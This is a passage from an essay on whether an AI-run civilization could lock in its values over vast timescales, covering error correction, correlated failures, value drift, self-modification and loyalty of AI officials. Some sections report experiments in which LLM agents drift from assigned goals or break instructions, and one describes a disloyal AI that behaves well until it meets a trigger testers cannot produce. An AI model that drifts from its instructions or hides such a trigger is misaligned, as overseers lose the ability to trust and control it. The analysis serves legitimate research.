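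Spreading the record across larger groups of blocks saves even more space, but it makes repairs harder and data loss more likely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Making Wide Stripes Practical*, note that rebuilding one lost block in a Reed-Solomon group with 128 data blocks requires reading 128 others. They also cite a Google field study in which groups of 80 blocks suffered four or more failures four times as often as groups of 50. In their own model, a code with four parity blocks has a mean time to data loss of 2.66 × 10¹⁷ years when it protects six data blocks, but only 1.90 × 10¹⁴ years when it protects 24. A controller with plenty of storage would probably not minimize the storage overhead.

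If a civilization stored everything 25 times, it could multiply its usable storage by ten by cutting back to 2.5 copies. But if it used efficient codes with a twofold overhead, abandoning error correction altogether would only double its storage, and a tenfold gain would have to come from relaxing some other precaution. Trammell's storage offer is still a useful test case, but error correction is a poor example of what the controller would be giving up.

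If the controller protects only the files that matter, as Finnveden suggested, the protection takes up almost none of its storage. Suppose that the minds of its decision-makers fit into one petabyte and that the civilization has a million petabytes of storage. Even the wasteful 25-fold scheme takes 25 petabytes, or 0.0025 per cent of the total. An additional site takes five more petabytes and divides the chance of losing every site by a thousand, which gives a protection effectiveness k of about 1.4 million for this hazard. The figure for total storage is invented, but a controller with access to even one solar system could easily spare this much.

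### Computing with unreliable parts

Errors can also arise outside storage, because a stored mind has to think and the majority vote is a calculation on hardware that sometimes fails. Finnveden expected voting errors to be negligible compared with cosmic-ray flips if the designers kept errors in the voting from coinciding, but he acknowledged that the scheme might need slightly more than five copies.

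The mathematician John von Neumann first studied computing with noisy components in 1952. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes his scheme, in which several copies of a computation run in parallel and noisy majority gates keep the errors within correctable levels. Suppose each copy of an intermediate result has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a majority gate takes three copies as inputs. If the copies are independent, at least two are wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If the gate also gives the wrong output 1 per cent of the time, the overall error rate is about 3.7 per cent. A second round lowers it to 1.4 per cent, and with further rounds it settles just above 1 per cent. The gate's own faults keep the rate above zero, but errors no longer build up from one step to the next.

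In this three-input case, if a gate errs more than one time in six, each round adds more error than it removes and the results become increasingly random. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) describes a more general result by Evans and Schulman, who showed that reliable computation is impossible beyond a certain noise level. Modern hardware is far below this limit. Evans and Schulman also found that any reliable circuit of noisy gates must be at least a constant factor deeper than a noiseless one, where depth is the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence. Von Neumann's construction is also only a constant factor deeper, so no other construction could reduce its depth by more than a constant factor.

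The overhead in components is also modest. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) gives von Neumann's overhead as a factor proportional to the logarithm of N/ε, where N is the size of the noiseless circuit and ε is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made his argument rigorous. *AGI and Lock-In*, citing von Neumann and later work by Nicholas Pippenger, gives the total resources needed for an error-corrected computation with w operations as proportional to w log w. Going from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ would therefore double the redundancy needed per operation.

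A memory whose repair circuits are also unreliable can work in much the same way. *Reliable Memories Built from Unreliable Components Based on Expander Graphs* (2007) credits Taylor with the first study of storage systems built entirely from faulty parts, and Kuznetsov with refining his results. They wanted an equivalent of Shannon's theorem in which the number of components per stored bit stays fixed as the memory grows. *Performance of LDPC Codes Under Faulty Iterative Decoding* (2008) calls finding the smallest possible number a long-standing open problem. A controller wouldn't need to know the minimum, since it could use more components than that.

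All these methods make a computation give the same result as it would on perfect hardware, so they do not prevent a mind's values from changing through correct learning from what it sees.

### When copies fail together

Every probability so far has come from multiplying small probabilities together, which is valid only if the failures are independent. *AGI and Lock-In* treats independence as a reasonable assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events. A meteor that hits a computer affects all of its bits at once, and no error-correcting code inside the computer can undo that.

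In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues built a simple model of data loss when faults are correlated. After a fault in one copy, data loss depends on how likely the other copies are to fail before the system repairs it. The expected time to the next fault is multiplied by a correlation factor, α, which is 1 if faults are independent and close to 0 if one fault tends to bring on others. With r copies, the mean time to data loss is MV × (α × MV/MRV)ʳ⁻¹, where MV is the mean time to a fault and MRV is the mean time to repair it. Each extra copy therefore multiplies the record's expected lifetime by α × MV/MRV.

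In an example from Baker and colleagues, a disk fails about once in 1.4 million hours and takes 20 minutes to repair. If the faults are independent, each extra copy multiplies the data's lifetime by about four million. But they estimate that α, their measure of how independent the faults are, could be as low as two in a million, for instance if the repair software has a bug. Each extra copy would then multiply the lifetime by only about ten. They conclude that replication doesn't help much unless the copies also become more independent.

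Adding copies doesn't protect against events that would destroy or corrupt every copy at once. Suppose one such event happens every ten million years on average. The chance of getting through a billion years without one is e⁻¹⁰⁰, whether the controller has five sites or five thousand. To have a 99 per cent chance, it would have to make these events rarer than one in 100 billion years. The record can't fail less often than these events happen, so a controller that already has a few sites should focus on making them different from each other.

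Natural disasters seem to be a manageable threat to the record. *AGI and Lock-In* cites Ord's estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse, or about one in a million per year. A record that depended on humanity's survival would therefore have almost no chance of lasting a billion years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes become global catastrophes mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them. An AI civilization with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could survive this with its records intact.

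Ageing can also make copies fail together if they were made at the same time on the same material. Error correction can't recover data from a magnetic drive that has lost its magnetism. Baker and colleagues cite studies which found that CD-ROMs sold as lasting decades, or even 75 to 100 years, often lasted only two to five years. Finnveden therefore assumed that the controller would keep using and servicing its machines, and would move the data whenever one was about to fail. The record would then depend on a working civilization, which the controller wants anyway.

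Regular use also helps to reveal hidden damage. In Baker and colleagues' example of two mirrored disks, the chance of data loss in 50 years is 79 per cent if nobody looks for hidden faults, and 0.8 per cent if the system checks the disks three times a year. If faults are moderately correlated (α = 0.1), the chance of loss with these checks rises to 7.8 per cent. The bits can also survive while their meaning is lost. For example, camera companies have kept their image formats secret, which has left photographers with files that no program can open. A stored mind is less exposed to this problem than a text because it can explain itself, but only if someone can still run it.

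Running the same software at every site is probably a greater danger to the record than exposing every site to the same weather. *Keeping Bits Safe* cites several studies of file and storage systems that found bugs capable of causing data loss in every system they examined. Another study, of 1.5 million drives over 41 months, recorded more than 400,000 cases of silent corruption. The systems detected over 30,000 of these only while rebuilding data after a failure, when they most needed good copies. If every site runs the same program, one bug can damage the same data everywhere. Different programs on different hardware would give better protection but cost more to buy and run. Baker and colleagues call lack of money the biggest threat to digital preservation, but a controller would not have that problem.

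These findings also limit how far anyone should trust the 99.99 per cent. *Keeping Bits Safe* argues that models which assume independent errors and perfect software give only a minimum rate of loss, and that no affordable experiment could verify the reliability they predict. Even checking that a petabyte has an even chance of surviving a century of random decay would require watching a thousand petabytes for a year, and the test might find only about five flipped bits. A controller would have far more storage and time for such tests, but it still could not test for a kind of shared failure that happens once in a billion years. It would have to rely on arguments that no such failure exists.

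Deliberate tampering is the hardest case, because an attacker can choose which bits to change. Majority voting defeats an attacker who alters two of five copies, but if they alter three before the next repair, the repair will overwrite the two correct copies. An attacker who controls the repair program doesn't need to alter three. Formation Research agrees that error correction could preserve values indefinitely, and one of its proposals for breaking a bad lock-in is to disrupt this stability by injecting random noise into the controlling AI system while it runs.

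A controller could make tampering much harder by putting different groups in charge of different sites and keeping some copies offline, but neither is a complete defence. Baker and colleagues note that insiders are responsible for much of the abuse of computer systems, and that damage to offline copies may go unnoticed for longer because they are harder to check. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that a dominant institution could watch potential attackers closely, but identifies cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control would be needed. A single hack might cause more trouble in a world with centralized power than in a more divided one.

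## Drift through learning, self-improvement and argument

If a stored mind learns something that changes what it wants, error correction will preserve the new wants just as it preserved the old ones. A controller could avoid this by refusing to learn, but then it could do very little. To do more, it has to find out where the resources are, which of its machines are wearing out and how its subjects respond to its laws, and then adjust its rules of thumb to fit.

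In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change human values: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. People probably respond to these because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Engineers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could leave out many of these responses, so an AI official's values need not change as it ages or becomes unpopular. The effect of new information and arguments is harder to remove, because an official needs new information to do its job. Finnveden and colleagues think drift from learning might be exceptionally rare, but they are not confident.

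### Values with no place of their own

Drift would be a much smaller problem if a mind stored its values in a separate file that learning did not change. When a commenter on the forum asked whether lock-in would then be the default, Finnveden agreed that preserving such a mind's goals would be straightforward, since the controller could store the file with enough redundancy. He had mostly been imagining minds whose values are a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Human values seem to be like this, and humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone has studied.

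Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks advanced AI could easily turn out to be a "society" of interacting parts, each pursuing its own ends, with no overall utility function. Ecosystems and economies already work this way, and brains do to some extent. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2017 that the larger and more complex a system is, the harder it is to find a small part that holds its values, because so many parts affect what it does.

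Suppose a controller's health ministry has a rule to treat dying patients mercifully. How the ministry applies this rule depends on how its AI doctors estimate pain and which past cases they judge similar to new ones. If the doctors learn a faster way to estimate pain that slightly understates it, treatment will become less merciful even though nobody has changed the rule.

Present-day AI agents show a minor version of this. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored memories of a user's personality, such as thrift or impatience, and then set them tasks in which those traits were irrelevant. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the memories degraded the agents' choices of settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers repeatedly refined the scenarios to bring out the failure, so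 these rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use. But in these tests, learned facts about a user affected unrelated decisions even though nobody had given the agents a new goal.

Hanson suggested in 2018 that engineers might build AIs with "protected values", kept in small, redundant modules isolated from changes elsewhere in the system. He expected these AIs to drift much less internally, but thought competition would still change which values had influence. A single controller faces little competition, so it would gain more from protected values than anyone else. It would also need them more than human governments do. Tomasik points out that human brains are fairly similar and evolve slowly, which probably explains some of the stability of human values. Software can change its goals and architecture very quickly, so he expects advanced AI to speed up drift unless people work hard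 to prevent it.

### When the concepts change

Protecting the file isn't enough either, because the goal in it refers to things in the world, and the mind may change its view of what the world contains. An agent's ontology is the model it uses to predict and evaluate what happens. If the agent replaces it with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

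His first example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear in its model. The wording of its goal has not changed, but the agent no longer knows which states of the world satisfy it.

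He worked through a simpler case in detail. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. Most people would say it should still go to the right-hand end, but the agent's goal is defined as a score for each of four squares, and none of those corresponds exactly to any of the five.

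De Blanc's solution looks for a translation between the two models that keeps their predictions as similar as possible. The agent should be able to translate a square from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of a step to the left or right, translate the result back, and get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. Both models should also predict the same observations. In the best of ten computer searches, the old ends matched the new ends, and the new middle square matched each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore kept its score of 1 and the other squares got 0, as intuition suggests.

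The result is this tidy because the agent can recognize the ends. If it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a score of 1 and the new middle square a score of about 0.5, even though nobody decided that the middle square was half as good. De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, that it applies only to models with a finite number of states, and that it would take too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its sensory inputs, which don't depend on its ontology, but he rejects this because the agent might then manipulate the inputs.

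A controller's constitution would contain much harder concepts than "the right-hand end". For example, a guarantee of one vote per person is clear enough until people can copy themselves or merge. Two loyal courts with identical copies of the constitution might then interpret that guarantee in opposite ways. It may be impossible to say which court has drifted, because the controller's earlier self may never have considered the question.

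### A billion improvements

A controller may also want to improve the minds that govern for it. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving its changes correct is guaranteed to go wrong, because each change has an independent chance of failure.

Small risks add up over repeated modifications, just as a yearly drift hazard adds up over time. If each modification has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's goals, a billion of them have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. If the risk is one in a million each time, the expected number of corruptions is a thousand, and the chance of avoiding them all is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent over a billion modifications would require a risk of about one in 100 billion for each.

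These figures assume that the risk stays the same, but it might fall if each version of the AI is better than the last at checking its successor. If the first modification has a 1 per cent risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds about 2 per cent, however many modifications there are. If the risk falls more slowly, so that the nth modification has 1/n of the first one's risk, the total reaches about 19 per cent after a billion modifications and keeps rising. So "guaranteed" is too strong, but a controller would need evidence that its checking improves fast enough. A corrupted version might also be worse at checking than its predecessor.

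Yudkowsky's remedy is for the AI to prove that each change preserves its goals, which he thinks gives it a non-zero chance of success if everything else goes right. Tomasik doubts that this is practical, because he thinks advanced AI will most likely come from learning systems that are often impossible to interpret. He also suspects that systems that are easier to prove things about will be less able to learn without limit. Another difficulty is that a less intelligent system would have to approve a more intelligent one whose reasoning it can't fully follow. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about agents that protect their goals doesn't help here, because it assumes that the agent already knows how each possible successor would behave.

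A controller can take more time to improve itself than an AI with rivals can. Tomasik notes that competing AIs might have to sacrifice reliability to improve themselves quickly. A controller could spend a century on each modification and stop modifying itself once its minds were good enough.

### A better design for happiness

Wei Dai raised a different problem in the forum comments. He imagined a civilization that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most happiness. It fills space with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs then finds what looks like a convincing argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, and the new design is actually optimized for something else, but everyone accepts it because the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that is widespread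 in the civilization.

No modification has gone wrong here, and the civilization's stated goal has not changed. Its officials believe they are producing more happiness. But if the new hedonium feels nothing, q could be close to zero by the civilization's own stated standards.

The civilization could try to prevent this by locking in the original design instead of the abstract goal. Dai gave two reasons why this might not work. The original design could be flawed or very inefficient, and the civilization would be stuck with it. Another mistaken argument could also persuade the AIs that the best way to get more of the original design is acausal trade, which means cooperating with agents too distant to influence, based on reasoning about what they would do in return. The civilization would then spend its resources on a bargain that didn't exist, even though its goal had been fixed more precisely.

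Dai hoped that people would one day understand correct reasoning well enough to design AIs without such flaws, but he didn't know how to argue that this is feasible. Finnveden broadly agreed that the reliability of a civilization's thinking is an open question, but he was more optimistic. His best guess was that a competent civilization aiming for correctness would probably succeed, at least where correctness is well defined, because it's hard to stay wrong forever if many open-minded people have unlimited time and resources to find the mistake. He was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views.

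That exception is awkward for a controller that fears drift, since its attachment to its current views is why it wants protection. It would have to be open-minded about whether the new hedonium works but closed-minded about whether happiness matters, and some philosophical arguments bear on both questions.

### Experiments on AI agents

Researchers have started to measure how well AI agents stick to a goal over long tasks. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had each of four language models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received news stories and stakeholder emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to. The main drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in stocks that fit its assigned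 goal than it did without this pressure. The score ranges from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift).

When the goal was simply stated, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to reduce emissions. A firmer instruction, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore the other goal, removed nearly all of this drift. It was less effective when the agents first had to pursue profits as a means to reducing emissions later. In that setup, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks.

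Arike and colleagues also investigated why the agents drifted. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the agents probably weren't just forgetting an old instruction. When they kept the agents' history but replaced the agents' replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying patterns in their own past behavior, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

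The newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of the same kind of pressure. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 quarters, several continued the earlier model's drift, and some named the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. An agent can apparently pick up drift from its predecessor's records, which is a risk for any institution that relies on precedent.

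Drift can also depend on the direction in which an agent is pushed. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models twelve programming tasks each, with a standing instruction that favoured one value and code comments that favoured the opposite one. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini was told to save time by skipping a security check. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. In another experiment, by contrast, comments about usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule protecting privacy.

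Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to values that the models already hold strongly, such as security. If they are right, GPT-5 mini may have kept its original values, which prevailed over an instruction that conflicted with them. A controller whose written mandate differs from what its officials learned in training should expect something similar. However, the codebases were small, the choices were artificially binary, and every value pair related to safety.

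A controller may also fail to install its values in the first place. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, simulated a society of 1,238 people with profiles from an international survey of values. The characters had 3,895 conversations about subjects such as pensions and automation, and each remembered a summary of its earlier ones. By the strict measure, only 32 to 45 per cent of the characters, depending on the model, expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. After that, only 1.9 to 6.4 per cent drifted.

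The society as a whole still ended up quite different from the survey. Of the characters, 19.8 per cent were assigned moderate values on both of the survey's scales, but between 6.6 and 13.0 per cent had such values by the end. These percentages are approximate because another language model judged each character's values. Most of the gap probably comes from the initial failure, because Atif and colleagues compared the final values with the assigned ones, not with those the characters first expressed. A controller that measured drift only from its institution's first day of operation could easily miss this larger initial error.

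These experiments are weak evidence about what would happen over millions of years. The longest instrumental phase in the investment tests was 64 quarters, or 16 simulated years, and a run that a computer finishes in hours can't reveal a failure that takes centuries to develop. Even if 240 independent runs produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. The experiments also tested models that got their goals from a written instruction and did not learn permanently from what they did, whereas the controller would learn permanently and have goals of its own.

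### Fresh copies and majority votes

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes to limit drift mostly by giving the hardest decisions to the minds that have learned the least. When a new kind of case arises, the controller starts up a copy of an original mind, exactly as the founders stored it, to act as a judge that has had no chance to drift. The controller tells the judge only what it needs to know to decide the case, records the verdict and shuts it down. AI systems that do routine work can try to act as such a judge would recommend, and the controller can reset them often to a state it has already tested.

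Explaining a case to a judge from a million years ago might mean teaching it the science, history and vocabulary of a world it has never seen, and this kind of learning might change its values. Whoever writes the explanation also has a lot of influence over the verdict. The results of Menon and colleagues suggest that showing the judge the full record of its predecessors' decisions could pass their drift on to it. Tomasik has a similar worry about keeping a human in charge of big decisions. Voters already struggle to understand the policies of a single country, and a human would find it much harder to judge those of a galaxy full of faster and better-informed minds.

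To reduce this influence, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the facts and arguments in a different order. The copies can also comment on which summaries are fair. If their verdicts depend on the order of the arguments, and they agree that the order shouldn't matter, the process is flawed. The controller has some reason to trust a verdict that copies given a hundred different summaries all reach.

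A majority vote can deal with drift that is effectively random. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching a corrupted verdict, the chance that most of them do is only about 0.03 per cent. But voting doesn't help with an argument that fools every copy for the same reason, as in Dai's example, just as extra storage sites don't help against a bug they all share. Voting can even make matters worse. If each copy is independently 60 per cent likely to accept a bad argument, a majority of eleven will accept it 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

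Discussion among the copies might expose the mistake, but it could also spread it. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, showed a language model the answers of five others, after pushing some of these to an extreme on one of 56 values. For each point the others' average score moved, the model's own score moved an average of 0.32 points for the most independent of the five models tested, and 0.61 for the least independent. In the one model where they checked, the influence was stronger when the others reached the same position from more varied contexts. These scores measure opinions expressed under one fixed procedure, not underlying values. Still, they suggest that the copies should vote before and after they talk to each other, so that the controller can see how much the discussion changed their votes.

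The controller can also have less-informed minds supervise better-informed ones. A researcher might spend years on a problem while copies of it that have thought about the problem much less approve or reject each new idea. Other AIs could search for an accurate summary of the researcher's conclusions that would make the researcher's earlier self object. If the earlier self is sure that the researcher has broken a rule it never wanted anyone to break, the controller treats this as drift.

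That test would catch many real corruptions, but also a lot of moral progress. Tomasik remarks that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and gender equality. If a peasant's earlier self had held a veto, a series of good arguments could not have changed his views. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce every kind of value change, including change through reflection that many controllers would want. A controller that wants to allow endorsed change would have to accept some conclusions that its founders would have rejected on first hearing.

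### Refusing to inquire, and what it costs

Sometimes the copies will keep disagreeing, or an argument will reliably turn loyal minds disloyal. A cautious enough controller could avoid the argument. It would choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best, and train simple AI systems to recognize the argument and keep it away from everyone else. A more extreme controller could ban all philosophy that might change anyone's values. The most extreme could also halt technological and social change, so that no case arose that the founders hadn't considered. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because nobody would examine it closely enough to notice the incoherence.

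Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to reliably block all reasoning that exploits a flaw in the reasoner. Finnveden replied that a civilization could do it by being "unreasonably conservative", with most AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything that resembled ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai also questioned whether a civilization could stop philosophy while continuing with technology, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. For example, an engineer designing a machine that copies minds would soon need a view on whether the copy is the same person.

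The milder precautions also have drawbacks. Every reset erases what the mind has learned since the last one, and some skills may take longer to learn than the controller is willing to let a mind run. If a supervisor must approve every idea, the controller loses the ideas that make sense only to someone who has thought about them for years. Blocking an argument does harm whenever the argument is correct. If the new hedonium really had been twice as efficient, a civilization that refused to consider it would have produced only half the happiness it could have.

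Preventing drift may harm the minds involved. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets, and some kinds of testing, would raise severe ethical problems if anyone did them to humans. In one of their examples, copies of a digital person go through thousands of interviews, some highly stressful, or spend years in simulated environments. AI systems might be moral patients too, meaning beings whose interests matter morally. Finnveden and colleagues reply that it may be possible to design minds that these procedures don't harm, and that the procedures matter anyway because an unscrupulous controller could use them. A controller that cares about the welfare of all minds would have to count any harm as a loss by its own values, and if it ran enough unhappy judges, that loss could be greater than the one it was trying to prevent.

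Halting philosophy has a less obvious drawback if moral inquiry tends to lead everyone to the same conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues think it might, for instance if there are objective moral truths. Controllers that kept thinking about ethics would then end up with similar values wherever they started, so a controller could keep different values only by refusing to think about them. It would have to choose between its present values and the ones it would hold if it understood ethics better. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would choose to keep their present values.

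These drawbacks bear on Dai's objection that lock-in might be feasible only by losing 99 per cent of the universe's potential value. Finnveden and colleagues reply that they claim only that lock-in is feasible, and they accept that stability might sacrifice too much to be worth having. They say only that a civilization that wants to keep thinking could remove the other sources of instability, as far as its thinking allowed.

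We can work out when a controller would give up as much as Dai supposed. Suppose a future without drift is worth 1, a future with drift is worth q, and the chance of drift is p. Continuing to inquire is then worth 1 − p(1 − q) on average, while halting inquiry is worth 0.01 even if it works perfectly. Halting is better only if p(1 − q) is greater than 0.99. If drift would leave nothing of value (q = 0), the controller must be more than 99 per cent sure that drift will happen. If drift would do active harm (q = −1), any chance above 49.5 per cent is enough. If a typical drift preserves four-fifths of the value (q = 0.8), giving up this much to halt is never worthwhile.

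How much the controller would actually lose by halting would depend heavily on when it did so. If it stopped developing technology before it could leave Earth, it would lose everything it might have done elsewhere, and for a controller that wants as much as possible of something, 99 per cent could underestimate the loss. If it waited until its machines had reached other stars and it had settled the philosophical questions it most needed to answer, it might lose very little. But by then it would already have done most of its learning and taken most of the risk that halting was supposed to prevent.

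## Drift through delegation, faction and distance

A controller rarely acts through a single mind. A dictator governs through ministers, a world republic through officials and assemblies, and an institution of AI systems through millions of copies, some of them perhaps around other stars. Even if none of these minds changed its values, the controller's conduct could drift, because power could pass to those who don't share the founders' aims.

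### Ministers who might become rulers

Human rulers have always had this problem, and how they handle it suggests what a controller might give up for faithful subordinates. A capable minister is more useful to a dictator than a mediocre one but also more dangerous, since someone who can run an army well could probably also organise a coup. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. One of them later called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how such regimes work but is poorly suited to precise estimates.

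A simple calculation shows why a dictator might prefer a mediocre minister. Suppose a competent one would make each year of rule 20 per cent more valuable to the dictator but add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a coup. If the dictator expects ten more years in power and would lose them all in a coup, the added risk reduces his expected rule by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 of a year, which exactly cancels the gain. He should therefore hire the competent minister if he expects only five more years, but not if he expects thirty.

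These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a long-run controller would care about loyalty far more than any human ruler has. If it stood to lose a million years of control and did not discount future years, an added risk of one in five million per year would cancel the same 20 per cent gain.

In a later paper, Egorov and Sonin describe how this preference can become ruinous. Repression reduces the threats to a ruler but raises the stakes, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. Bad decisions and repression then reinforce each other. They cite Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivization drive as disastrous decisions, and argue that in such cases better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop an enormous miscalculation. Choosing ministers for loyalty can therefore do much more harm than making a government somewhat less efficient, and the ruler may not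 know how much, because he didn't hire the people who could tell him.

Other models give different reasons for disloyalty. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016), a subordinate chooses in each period how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A subordinate with poor prospects outside the dictator's service has more reason to keep him in power. Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him through a palace or military coup. These are all formal models, and the famous disasters illustrate them without testing them. A test would have to measure loyalty and competence separately over many appointments and check whether the rulers with most to fear from a coup chose less competent ministers.

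### When the ruler dies

Ministers who are perfectly loyal to a ruler may not stay loyal to his ideas after he dies. Caplan argues that succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, based on what happened after Stalin and Mao. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In both countries the same party stayed in power, and the change came from men who had risen under the old leader. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk of permanent dictatorship, lists failed succession plans, war and resistance among the usual causes of totalitarian collapse.

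Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only four years to the average dictator's rule, which seems to contradict this. He used data on political leaders to model how age affects the chance of losing power, and then removed the effect of ageing. A new dictator is at high risk because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because he is getting old. Since the average dictator already rules for about twelve years or more, four extra years is an increase of up to a third. The increase isn't larger because relatively few dictators die of natural causes in office, and most are removed by the people around them.

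The two claims are compatible. Sandberg measured how long dictators rule, while Caplan was explaining how ideology changed when particular rulers died. Stalin and Mao were unusual in holding power until death, so an average dominated by dictators who lost power earlier is weak evidence about them.

An average is also the wrong statistic for judging whether one ruler could last extremely long. One reply to Sandberg was that perhaps 2 per cent of dictators could work out how to keep control for a thousand years or more if they didn't age, and that the data are not rich enough to show it. Those few alone would add about 20 years to the average, five times Sandberg's whole estimate. The 2 per cent is a guess, but records of rulers who all aged can't rule it out. Ageing may also matter more now than it did in much of the historical data. According to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*,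 the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

A controller could avoid repeated successions by handing power once to an AI system that never needs a successor. *AGI and Lock-In* points out that founders might prefer this even if the system only mostly shared their values, because the alternative is an imperfect transfer in every generation. If the single handover preserves 90 per cent of what the founders value, and each human generation preserves 99 per cent of what it received, the human line preserves more for the first ten generations, or about three centuries, and less after that. This comparison assumes that the AI system doesn't drift later, and that the founders regard each generation's changes as a loss. Founders who wanted their descendants to make up their own minds would object more to the handover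 than to those changes.

### What loyal copies would fix

AI officials would remove several of these problems. They would not age, and an official with no desire for power or promotion would have no reason to plot. The trade-off between loyalty and competence would also largely disappear, because a controller that had built one loyal and competent official could copy it as often as needed.

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups, which a state's essential supporters launch or allow, from rebellions, which could succeed even if those supporters opposed them. Replacing soldiers and security officers with loyal AI systems would eliminate coups, and rebellions would be implausible if the controller were much stronger than its population. The controller could even replace its whole population with loyal AI systems, but Finnveden and colleagues think stability would require far less. It could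 instead have one loyal AI system constantly watch each person or system that isn't reliably loyal. They expect this to be more than is needed too, and think it would take only a small part of the economy because AI systems will probably far outnumber humans.

All of this requires loyal officials. Ensuring loyalty is easier for a dominant controller than for today's AI developers, because its systems need only human-level ability and don't have to compete with less carefully built ones. It can use very slow and wasteful methods to check them. But copying alone is not enough. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because people have partly self-regarding goals. For example, each copy of an ambitious minister would want the top job.

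Testing might also miss a disloyal system. It could behave well until it saw an input the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but may be practically impossible to find. The controller could supervise officials whenever such an input appeared, or examine their internal workings for signs of the plan. Either method might work, but it would have to work for every widely copied design, since all copies of an official would share its hidden flaws.

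Loyal officials also cannot settle disagreements among the people they serve. If five founders share control, their officials need to know whose orders to follow when the founders disagree. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would stop any of them from breaking the agreement later. This works best for disputes the founders foresaw. In a republic, officials loyal to the electorate will serve each new generation of voters, who could still replace the founders' values. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the founders approved of the process.

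### Splintering

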